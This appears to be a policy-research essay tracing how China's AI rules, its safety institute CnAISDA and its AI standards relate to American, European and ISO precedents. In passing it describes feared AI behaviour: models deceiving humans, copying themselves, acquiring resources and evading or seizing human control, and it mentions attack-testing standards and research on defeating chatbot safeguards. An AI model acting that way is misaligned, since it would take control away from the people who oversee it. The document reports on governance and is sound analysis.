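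This is good evidence that Chinese writers took much of their description of the problem from the United States. It is weaker evidence that the rules were borrowed, because Chinese incidents came just before the legal changes. Lawmakers proposed a ban on face-swapping without consent two months after the viral video, and the 2019 labeling rule followed an outcry over Zao, a Chinese face-swapping app. The outcry explains why the CAC acted quickly, but not where its drafters got the idea of labels, which they may have borrowed.

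The term "deep synthesis" came from Tencent, the company that owns the messaging app WeChat. In May 2020 its in-house think tank published a report that proposed the term as a replacement for "deepfake", arguing that "deepfake" was unscientific and stigmatized a useful technology. Chinese state media had never used "deep synthesis" before the report, and the party's Central Committee was still writing about deepfakes in December 2020. In January 2022 the CAC put Tencent's term in the title of its draft. The phrase is so unusual that the CAC is unlikely to have invented it independently, although Sheehan could not establish how it reached the drafters.

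Tencent's report described many kinds of AI-generated content to show how useful they were. The regulation covered that whole range, including text, so Tencent may have come to regret the report's success. The report also summarized American and European proposals on deepfakes, so some Chinese readers learned about foreign law from a company that was arguing for light regulation.

### The registry and New York City

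Sheehan suggests a specific foreign model for only one of these tools, the algorithm registry. While the CAC was consulting on the algorithm rules, one expert pointed to New York City's new directory of the algorithms its agencies used. Both systems briefly describe what an algorithm does and sometimes the data it relies on.

But Chinese authorities already kept registries of construction projects, books and car colors, and the CAC had opened one for blockchain services in 2019. The legal scholar Liu Deliang had called for an algorithm registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus medical treatment advertised on the search engine Baidu. China's registry also serves to help the government monitor companies, unlike New York's directory, which helps citizens monitor their government.

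The expert's remark is a traceable contact, which most claims of borrowing lack. Still, the CAC might well have created a registry without it, so the general resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing. The decision to publish part of each filing is a better candidate, because Sheehan describes it as new for a Chinese registry and the New York directory did the same. This is only a guess, since nobody involved has said the idea was borrowed.

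### ChatGPT and the 2023 measures

Officials signed the deep synthesis rules on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules technically covered chatbots, but their drafters had fake pictures and video in mind. According to Sheehan, ChatGPT and the public interest in it prompted the next regulation. The release was an outside shock that every government could see, but it did not come with another country's policy for China to borrow.

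The CAC produced a draft in less than five months, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). The final text, published three months later, was considerably milder.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of products, and services to the public | Services to the public, with an exemption for work that stays in-house |
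| Accuracy | Output must be "true and accurate" | Providers take "effective measures" to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is accurate and objective | Providers must work to make it more so |
| Banned output | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Correct the problem and report it, with no deadline |
| Assessment and filing | All services to the public, before launch | Services that could sway opinion or mobilize people |
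| Users | Real-name checks, no profiling | Neither clause |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | None of its own |

Some of these concessions were smaller than they look. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) notes that other rules may still require companies to verify users. The final text was also tougher in places. It requires providers to give inspectors technical and data support, and allows the authorities to act against foreign services that break the rules.

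In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng attribute several changes to feedback from industry and legal experts. They name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk, along with research institutes tied to ministries such as MIIT. The International Bar Association's *Comparative analysis of the interim administrative provisions on generative AI services* likewise links the weaker accuracy rule to commentators' criticism. The evidence is indirect. Sun and Zeng's earlier article, *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (2023), used public statements by companies and lawyers as a guide to what their formal comments probably contained.

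Other parts of the government probably pressed for changes too. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six more agencies signed the final version, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). One was the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. The final text added articles on encouraging innovation and on giving development and security equal weight, which suit an economic planner better than an internet censor. The comment period closed on May 10 and the CAC approved a text internally on May 23, which left little time to digest public comments, so some of the rewriting may have started earlier. All the groups Sun and Zeng name as pressing for changes were Chinese.

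### The general AI law

Europe might have had more influence on a general AI law. Sheehan reports that Chinese policy analysts had followed the debate over the European Union's AI Act and hoped to learn from it, but the act moved so slowly that China had to write its first rules without it. When the State Council announced preparations for a Chinese AI law in June 2023, Sheehan thought a draft could appear that year or the next.

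Two groups of scholars wrote their own drafts. One was at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and the other included Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, who also helped draft TC260's 2024 requirements and the 2025 standard. Sun and Zeng note that the Academy's draft, unlike the interim measures, did not appear to apply only to services for the public. A law that broad would look more European than anything the CAC had issued.

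China had its own precedent for such a law, so that resemblance would not show European influence. Its Cybersecurity Law of 2017 drew together years of narrower internet rules, and Sheehan expected the AI law to do the same for the rules on algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. Neither of the scholars' drafts has become law. Lawmakers settled for the AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, so those narrower AI rules are still the ones that bind companies.

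### How much was borrowed

Sheehan's 2024 summary says Chinese actors "analyze, adopt, and adapt" American ideas, and it gives two examples. One is New York's algorithm directory, which the body of the study calls only a possible inspiration. The other is a fake video of Barack Obama that Buzzfeed helped make. Chinese articles cited the video, but it is not a policy. The studies show convincingly that Chinese experts read foreign work. For example, Tsinghua's governance institute wrote reports on what China could learn from algorithm rules abroad. The studies contain much less evidence of adoption, and even the New York case would count as inspiration, the loosest degree of transfer.

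The reference list of the 2025 standard contains only Chinese documents. This is some evidence against borrowing from abroad, since Chinese standards bodies normally acknowledge the international standards they adopt.

One passage in TC260's 2024 requirements looks foreign. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. The three CAC regulations contain nothing like it, but researchers in the United States and Britain published very similar lists in 2023. The passage did not affect the test, because the 31 risks do not include deception by a model, self-replication or weapons. The 2025 standard omitted the passage.

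## How did concern about catastrophic AI risk enter Chinese institutions?

While the CAC was regulating what algorithms could publish, a small group of Chinese scientists worried that future AI systems might escape human control and do damage on the scale of a pandemic or a war. They were discussing this risk by the late 2010s. In February 2025, Chinese experts who shared the concern launched CnAISDA, which introduced itself abroad as China's AI safety institute.

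Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) give the fullest account of this in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. They conclude that safety ideas can spread between rival political systems without a treaty if the ideas suit the national interest and well-connected local people adapt them. Much of the planning was private, so interviews were probably the only way to study it, but people who help build an institution tend to remember its origins as a successful campaign. The study also follows a single network that succeeded, a weakness Cross found in research on expert networks.

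### The first Chinese warnings

In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who runs a security research center at Tsinghua University, led the writing of a set of AI principles, including one that AI should be safe and controllable. It is unclear how much this reflected concern about catastrophic risk. Chinese leaders had been calling for "controllable" AI for years, and Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, thinks they mostly meant national security and Chinese control over the technology.

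In a 2021 paper, Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory, and his coauthors discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with the full range of human mental abilities. They described an "intelligence explosion," in which such a system keeps improving itself until it far surpasses people, and argued that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic." Sheehan notes that researchers elsewhere had been debating the same argument for years, so Gao's team very probably took it from them. The paper mattered because of Gao's standing. By 2024, he was still the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top leadership body.

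The idea appeared in a government document that September. An expert committee chaired by Xue Lan, under the Ministry of Science and Technology, published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control." The norms were not binding, and only one ministry backed them.

ChatGPT made catastrophic AI risk a much more prominent subject. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng Yi and other leading Chinese academics and industry figures signed it. In October, Xue and the computer scientist Andrew Yao co-wrote a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calling on big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The same month, Yao and other Chinese scientists signed a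 statement with Western colleagues at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

Yao was well placed to carry such ideas to China. He spent thirty years at American universities and won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. Founders of several leading AI companies came through his elite undergraduate class there. He began mentioning AI safety in talks around 2020. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

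The 2023 statement cannot have introduced Chinese scientists to the idea of catastrophic AI risk, because Gao had published it two years earlier. Singer and colleagues credit the statement and the Bletchley summit with making AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China. This is plausible but hard to test, because every government already had a reason to think about powerful AI after the recent release of ChatGPT.

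### Bletchley Park and the international report

In October 2023 Xi Jinping introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative with a call to keep AI "always" under human control. The wording nearly repeats the sentence from Xue's committee. This similarity between two Chinese documents is the best textual evidence that the experts' language had reached the top of the party.

A few weeks later Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and, despite strong objections, invited China. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, led a delegation of academics. China, the United States and 27 other parties signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." Sheehan doubts that the signature shows much about what Chinese leaders believed, because the declaration imposed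 no duties and Beijing had long worried that other countries would shut it out of AI governance.

Chinese scientists also worked on the *International AI Safety Report* as a result of Bletchley. The report, which Britain commissioned and Bengio leads, reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, another leading Chinese scientist, were senior advisers on the interim version of May 2024. Zeng Yi sat on the expert advisory panel, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was on the writing team.

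There is less evidence that Chinese policymakers use the *International AI Safety Report*. One place such use might appear is CAICT's 2025 review of AI safety, whose four authors came from CAICT, the AI Industry Alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Jeffrey Ding described them as "very plugged into" foreign work, citing their use of a German-based team's paper on defeating chatbots' safeguards, an international security group's list of software vulnerabilities, and Stanford University's AI Index. The *International AI Safety Report* was not among his examples. The Chinese experts who participated in the report knew what it contained and may have influenced it, but their participation does not show that it affected Chinese policy.

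### A Chinese safety institute

At the Bletchley summit, the British and American governments announced the world's first two AI safety institutes. According to Singer and colleagues, this gave Chinese experts a model to copy and a group of institutes to join. The idea of a Chinese institute came up publicly in June 2024 at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research center. Max Tegmark, a physicist based in the United States, raised the subject of AI safety, and several Chinese panelists responded enthusiastically to the idea.

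In the months of maneuvering that followed, would-be institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent China's AI safety institute. In September Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network." In November the US Commerce Department brought together an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco. China was not among the ten founding members, although individual Chinese experts attended some of the meetings. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) records speculation at the time that the organizers wanted only like-minded countries, that the Chinese bureaucracy was too slow, or that officials feared announcing an institute and then not getting an invitation.

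CnAISDA finally appeared at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Three people did much to make it credible:

- Yao supplied scientific authority.
- Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and had worked on AI principles for the science ministry, so he knew how to get an idea into a Chinese document.
- Fu is not on the association's website, but she became its public champion. She presented it in Paris and in a Hong Kong newspaper as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes. In the same article she defended open-source AI, a Chinese strength, against Bengio's warnings that releasing ever more powerful models could be catastrophic.

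The institution they helped to create differs a good deal from its models.

| | Britain and the United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New bodies inside government | A network of eight existing universities, laboratories and think tanks |
| Main work | Testing frontier models, research, contact with other institutes | Representing China in talks with other institutes, advising the government |
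| Who tests models | The institute | Some of the members, separately |
| Resources | In Britain, about £50 million a year and over 100 staff | No staff or budget of its own as of October 2025 |
| Link to government | Part of it | Government support, with the exact relationship unclear |

CnAISDA's founders kept the role of national counterpart to foreign safety institutes and the concern with catastrophic risk, though they could have dropped either. When France and India announced their own institutes in January 2025, they did not mention that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA's launch document, by contrast, refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humans." It also lists the purposes of safety institutes as evaluation, research and standard setting, which are close to the three functions Britain gave its institute in 2023.

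China set up a coalition of eight members instead of a single testing agency. A single agency would have forced the government to choose among institutions that all wanted the job, and it might have led to new requirements for Chinese developers. One member of the coalition, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has so little to do with AI safety that Singer and colleagues wonder whether it is there to represent industry.

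The founders also changed the emphasis for different audiences. The association's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. The English text of the launch document proposes setting "early warning thresholds" for dangerous systems. The Chinese text proposes only early warning (预警) and doesn't mention a threshold, which is the part someone could check.

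AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by the same three researchers, likens the coalition to the Canadian and French institutes. The idea is unlikely to have come from France, because Zeng's slide used the word "network" four months before the French announcement. It may have come from Canada, but China has several rival institutions and could easily have come up with a coalition by itself.

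The evidence that China borrowed the idea of a safety institute is very good by the standards of this subject. The founders named the foreign examples they followed, the dates are consistent with borrowing, and some of the same experts had spent the previous two years working with foreign scientists. The founders also changed the idea, which is a clear case of what Acharya calls localization.

Governments organized the summits at Bletchley and Paris, and the lack of a Chinese member in an official network gave Beijing a reason to create one. Expert contacts seem unlikely to have produced CnAISDA without the summits and the network. Singer and colleagues' claim that ideas can spread "without requiring formal international institutions" therefore needs qualifying, even though no treaty was involved.

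The association has changed little since. In July 2026 it held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai for more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Yao presented a Tsinghua team's progress on automated testing of frontier models and named "long-horizon loss of control" as one of three main risks. The participants also discussed the purpose of AI safety institutions. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that the new World AI Cooperation Organization would replace CnAISDA as China's main organization in this area, but at the time of the meeting CnAISDA still described itself as "representing China."

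### What Chinese leaders have said

In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years, called for a system to supervise AI safety. The call appears in a passage of the plenum's decision on public safety, after food and drugs, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Sheehan infers from this placement that the party had large-scale dangers in mind, since AI-generated content comes up in another section. But the official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, and did not explicitly mention frontier risks.

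Chinese leaders' warnings about AI became stronger in 2025. At Davos in January, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that reckless competition over AI would lead to a "gray rhino," a large and obvious danger that people ignore. The remark appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a collection by MIRI, an American group that campaigns on AI risk. In April, Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

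The measures that followed were narrower. In September 2025, TC260 published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, which *AI Safety in China #23* links to Xi's instructions in April. The guidelines cover harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks, but do not mention loss of control. The AI clause that lawmakers added to the Cybersecurity Law in October commits the state to support AI research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring and evaluation. It does not specify any danger, and it is in a chapter about what the government will support and promote.

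Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 contained his first known mention of "loss of control" (失控) as a risk of AI in particular, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. In January he had used the idea at a Politburo session about future technologies in general. Foreign readers could easily miss the change, because the phrase does not appear in the safety passage of the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026). That passage has "ensure that AI is always under human control," the same wording as in English translations of the 2021 norms.

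Arcesati was not sure that Xi meant the same thing by human control as AI safety researchers, who worry mostly about systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. An essay published in the party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech treated human control more broadly, as the preservation of human judgment and power in an age of AI. But Xi also distinguished between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, and Arcesati thought "inherent" might refer to flaws in the models themselves.

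Other officials have kept to older concerns. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in a CAC magazine that hostile forces were using AI to spread political rumors and that this threatened China's "political, institutional and ideological security" (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). He also discussed AI that finds weaknesses in computer systems.

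That month the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the American government to coordinate with China on slowing AI development. On September 14 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering," according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The same day, TC260 released the third version of its framework, which gives examples of loss of control.

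### Is the concern sincere?

People who think the concern is real and growing can cite much more than speeches. Xue told the newsletter Pekingnology that losing control was the most worrying kind of AI risk. According to China Daily, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the core aim of AI safety governance had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. In February 2026 a *People's Daily* commentator interviewed Zeng about superintelligence, and China Daily published the conversation under the headline "Better slow than sorry" (*Superintelligence development*, 2026). Concordia AI found that Chinese researchers' monthly output of frontier safety papers rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column in Jewish World Review.

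Some legal scholars want the state to have emergency powers over AI. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led work on one of the unofficial draft AI laws, has cited leading scientists' warnings about superintelligent systems. He argues that the State Council should be able to suspend the development or use of an AI technology that threatens human survival.

Skeptics also have good evidence, some of it from CnAISDA's member institutions. In November 2025 CAICT published a scheme for ranking AI risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the scheme gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. CAICT judged the possible harm very high but the near-term likelihood low, and recommended long-term monitoring. This was a considered judgment, and many American researchers would have agreed with it at the time, but it expresses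 much less concern than Yao's warning about elimination.

CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about power-seeking and hostility to humanity, according to ChinAI. The update published a year later covered only models' tendency to make things up (hallucination). CAICT observed that foreign evaluations concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones mostly check whether models comply with Chinese laws, policies and values.

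Another explanation is international standing. Singer and colleagues, who are sympathetic to CnAISDA's founders, think the government backed it mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that Beijing saw the safety of its most advanced models as a distant problem while those models lagged. Now that they are close to the frontier, she said, China needs to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns. But a Chinese laboratory could also now be the first to build a system that misbehaves badly, so even a government that cared only about its own security would have more reason to worry than it did in 2023.

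The United States lost much of its official interest in AI safety in early 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety." Chinese leaders' statements on the subject grew stronger after that. A simple desire to please Washington does not explain this timing, since American approval was no longer much of a reward, but the leaders may have had other audiences, such as Europe and the developing world.

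The two readings partly describe different people. It is hard to doubt Yao and Zeng, who have given the same warning for years in China as well as abroad. Officials' views are less clear. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), most Chinese policymakers see AI as powerful but governable. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that Chinese technology and policy circles, much like Americans, were skeptical of calls for a slowdown but did not reject them outright. Top leaders are probably more worried than they were in 2023, but few of their measures so far are aimed at loss of control.

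Actions that require sacrifices at home and that few foreigners would notice would be better evidence that China's leaders are concerned about catastrophic AI risk than more speeches, which a government that wanted only prestige would also make. The clearest evidence would be a binding rule that developers test for loss of control before release, followed by a regulator blocking the release of a strong Chinese model that failed. China's current test for chatbots does not cover loss of control. Funding and staffing an institution that tests models inside China would also be evidence. AI Frontiers likewise treats a larger domestic role for CnAISDA as stronger evidence of the leadership's concern than anything it has done abroad.

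Limits on open-source releases would be harder to interpret. They would make dangerous models more difficult to misuse, but Arcesati points out that Beijing might impose them to stop its technology from leaking to competitors.

Negotiations could also show whether Chinese officials have seriously worked on a risk. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that this is often obvious in a technical conversation. Officials who can explain how they test for the risk, and what they did when a model failed, have probably done the work. If they offer to do more on safety in return for American chips, they are treating safety as a concession to the United States rather than as protection for China.

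## What do standards documents carry between the two countries?

American and Chinese officials need compatible terms for a risk before they can compare how they test for it, and many of those terms come from standards. A standard is a published document that sets out definitions, requirements or recommended methods for a technical task. Committees of engineers and other specialists write most standards, and anyone may use them. A Chinese committee can adopt an international definition as routine technical work, without having to admit that a rival government influenced it. Trade law also encourages this, since members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

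Voluntary documents can also gain force gradually. Borden Ladner Gervais' *NIST Issues Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that regulators and companies often treat NIST's voluntary standards as best practice. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, both voluntary, and expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster. Four months after the first version of its framework, TC260 published a plan for the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second version, it invited organizations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks.

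### The Chinese framework beside NIST's

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks, half inherent in the technology (flaws in models, data and systems) and half from its use. A table at the end pairs each risk with technical countermeasures and governance measures.

NIST's framework is older and dates from January 2023, according to *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024). It divides an organization's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In practice, the organization assigns responsibility for AI risk, works out where a system could do harm, tests it, and decides what to do about the results. A companion profile on generative AI, published in July 2024, lists 12 risks and suggests actions for each. The profile came out six weeks before TC260's framework, and a public draft had been available since April,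 so the Chinese drafters had time to read both American documents.

Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the new version added five levels of severity and a third category of risk, for wider effects on society and the environment. It also arranged its advice by stage in a system's life, instead of addressing developers, service providers and users separately as the first version had.

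| Subject | NIST's framework and profile | TC260's framework | What the comparison proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life cycle | Stages from planning to use, adapted from the OECD | Stages listed in 1.0; advice arranged by stage in 2.0 | Little, since ISO standards also use a life cycle |
| Bias, robustness, explainability | Among the qualities of trustworthy AI | Among the risks from models | Little, for the same reason |
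| Made-up output | "Confabulation" | "Hallucination" | Slight evidence against copying from the profile |
| Supply chain | Outside components that users cannot easily check | Flawed components, and foreign export restrictions | A partly shared heading with a Chinese addition |
| Environmental cost | In the 2024 profile | Absent from 1.0, present in 2.0 | Borrowing is possible, but new data centers explain it as well |
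| Weapons misuse | In the 2024 profile | In both versions | A shared concern, though the Chinese wording has another source |
| Loss of control | No separate risk | In both versions, with more emphasis in 2.0 | TC260 did not get this risk from NIST |

NIST deliberately left "speculative" risks from more advanced future systems out of its profile, but TC260 has included them since version 1.0 of its framework. The last risk in that version, listed under ethics, is that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0 put human control first in an appendix on trustworthy AI and proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. NIST's framework also mentions the ability to shut down a system that misbehaves, but the idea is so obvious that TC260 could have arrived at it independently.

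In a wider comparison, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found much the same mixture. They coded 44 American and Chinese documents, all collected before TC260 released its framework, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. NIST's framework and TC260's generative AI requirements, for instance, largely agreed on transparency toward users. But the researchers were looking for subjects that the two countries could discuss, and left out international declarations, which are among the most likely common sources. Their results are good evidence of convergence, though they provide almost no evidence of whether either country borrowed from the other.

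CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on governing AI risk, matches the structure of NIST's framework more closely. It proposes a sequence of governance, risk identification, risk assessment and risk response, which correspond in order to NIST's govern, map, measure and manage. CAICT also acknowledges in the preface that it drew widely on international experience. But identifying, assessing and treating risks is also the sequence in ISO 31000, a general risk management standard that long predates both documents. Only the placement of governance as the first of four steps points to NIST in particular, and that is weak evidence of influence.

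### Wording from an American executive order

The best textual evidence of borrowing in version 1.0 points to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order defined "dual-use foundation models" by the harm they might do, and TC260's paragraph on the misuse of "dual-use items and technologies" has very similar wording.

| Executive order, October 2023 | TC260's framework, September 2024 |
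|---|---|
| "non-experts" | "non-experts" |
| "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" | "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and missiles |
| "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | "automatic vulnerability discovering and exploiting" |
| "a wide range of potential targets" | "a wide range of potential targets" |

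Two groups of experts working independently would be very unlikely to choose the same four verbs in the same order, apply them to non-experts, and then move on to automated attacks on a wide range of potential targets, even if both worried about weapons and hacking. The verbs are in the same order in the Chinese text, so the match is not an accident of translation.

The more serious alternative is that both texts drew on a common source. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in mid-2024, discusses both dangers in one passage but doesn't use the words "non-experts" or "synthesize." Many American documents repeated the order's definition, so TC260's drafters may have found it secondhand, though the wording would still be American. Nobody involved appears to have confirmed the borrowing, but it is hard to think of a better explanation.

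TC260 adapted what it took from the American order. It dropped radiological weapons and added missiles, so that the list matches the usual grouping in Chinese export controls. The order's third danger was a model that evades human control through deception, and TC260 wrote its own, quite different passage on this. Version 1.0 also proposes registering AI systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity. The American order and the European act both had a computing threshold for reporting, while China already used registration as a regulatory tool.

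Wording from Biden's order remained in the Chinese framework for eight months after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Version 2.0, as quoted in Jiang (2025), *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, uses a different list of verbs and calls the people who might misuse a model for weapons "extremists or terrorists." A researcher who read only version 2.0 would probably miss the connection to Biden's order.

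TC260's text is equally available to Americans. The committee publishes official English translations, and the American policy archive AGORA labels its entry, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), an "Editors' Pick". SESEC considered the first version neutral and flexible enough for other countries to adopt. None of this shows that an American standards writer has used the text.

### The committee both countries sit on

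International AI standards come mainly from a committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. ISO and the IEC, two standards organizations based in Geneva, created it in 2017. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. The committee held its first full meeting in Beijing in April 2018, and its first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for Huawei at the time.

Two of the ISO/IEC standards on AI bear directly on safety. ISO/IEC 23894, from February 2023, applies the general risk management method of ISO 31000 to AI. An organization identifies, analyzes, evaluates and treats its risks, and continues to monitor them. ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023, sets requirements for a management system. A company must adopt an AI policy, assess how its systems affect people, choose controls, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the company, which shows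 that it has procedures for managing risk but not that any given model is safe.

In late 2024, China adopted ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that Chinese experts had helped to write, as the national standard GB/T 45081. The Chinese standard has identical content and openly acknowledges its source. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, named the same ISO standard alongside NIST's framework as an acceptable basis for a company's risk program. The Chinese standards agency and the Colorado legislature both endorsed the ISO standard without borrowing from each other.

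NIST also draws on ISO. Its framework uses definitions from ISO documents, and NIST has published a table matching its recommendations to those in ISO/IEC 23894. Many resemblances between the NIST and TC260 frameworks may therefore come from ISO, so they are weak evidence that either body borrowed from the other.

The China Electronics Standardization Institute runs the secretariats of both TC260 and the separate Chinese committee that sends experts to SC 42. The institute is also listed first among the drafters of a January 2026 TC260 draft guide on using AI safely. An idea from an ISO meeting could therefore reach TC260 through colleagues at the institute.

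It is much harder to find out who first brought an idea to ISO, because ISO does not normally publish its working drafts or national delegations' comments on them. A clause may have started with an engineer from California or Shenzhen, but in the published standard it is attributed only to the committee.

### Testing standards with both countries' companies on the cover

Companies also meet outside the official committees. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a Geneva-based organization, released two standards at a United Nations science and technology meeting, one for security testing of applications built on generative AI and one for testing large language models themselves. The second standard sorted attacks on a model into four grades of intensity.

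The listed contributors came from companies in both countries, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Ant Group, Baidu and Tencent. Employees of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, wrote the language model standard, and employees of American companies reviewed it. So American and Chinese engineers had worked on the same instructions for attacking and testing a chatbot five months before TC260 released its framework.

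But a name on a contributors' page is weak evidence of influence. A reviewer may have rewritten half the document or answered one email, and an employee's participation does not commit the employer to anything. The academy also cannot require anyone to use its standards. Showing that these standards mattered would require finding the four grades of attack, or an equally distinctive feature, in later company or government tests. Ant Group is a sensible place to look because it is also among the drafters of TC260's January 2026 guide.

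### Who had the idea of labeling AI content?

China and California both require two kinds of label on AI-generated media, one that people can see and one that software can read. The rules are so similar that one may appear to have borrowed from the other.

China's labeling rules took effect on September 1, 2025. A provider must put a visible ("explicit") label on synthetic content that could mislead the public. It must also write a hidden ("implicit") label into the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the file. A mandatory national standard specifies a metadata field named "AIGC," which records whether the content is AI-generated, which company produced it and a reference number. Platforms that distribute the content must check for this field. They mark the content as confirmed AI output if they find a hidden label, possible if the user says it is AI-generated, and suspected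 if they find only technical signs.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must put a hidden ("latent") disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible ("manifest") one, and supply a free detection tool. The hidden disclosure must include the provider's name, the system's version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Lawmakers later moved the start date from January to August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 2027.

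The American technical standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record of how it made or changed a file. If someone alters the file afterward, the signature no longer matches. News organizations wanted this partly to prove that their photographs were real. China's field mainly marks artificial content and identifies the company responsible, and a cryptographic signature is optional.

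| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | A bill in the US House would require a hidden watermark and a visible statement on deepfakes; it never passes |
| November 2019 | The CAC requires visible labels on fake audio and video |
| January 2022 | C2PA publishes its first full specification, and within days the CAC drafts its deep synthesis rules, with watermarks and visible labels |
| August 2023 | A TC260 guide describes visible and hidden labels for generative AI |
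| January 2024 | A California senator introduces the transparency bill |
| September 2024 | In less than two weeks, TC260's framework calls for explicit and implicit labels, the CAC drafts its labeling rules, and California's governor signs the act |

California could not have been the source of China's approach, because TC260 had described both kinds of label before the California bill existed. An earlier American source is possible. The 2019 House bill already combined a watermark with a visible notice, and Tencent's 2020 report on deep synthesis summarized American proposals on deepfakes for Chinese readers. Both preceded the CAC's 2022 draft, so the idea could plausibly have moved from Washington to Beijing even though Congress rejected it, but the evidence does not show that it did. China could also have arrived at the idea independently, since a visible label and a hidden one are the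 two obvious ways to mark a file.

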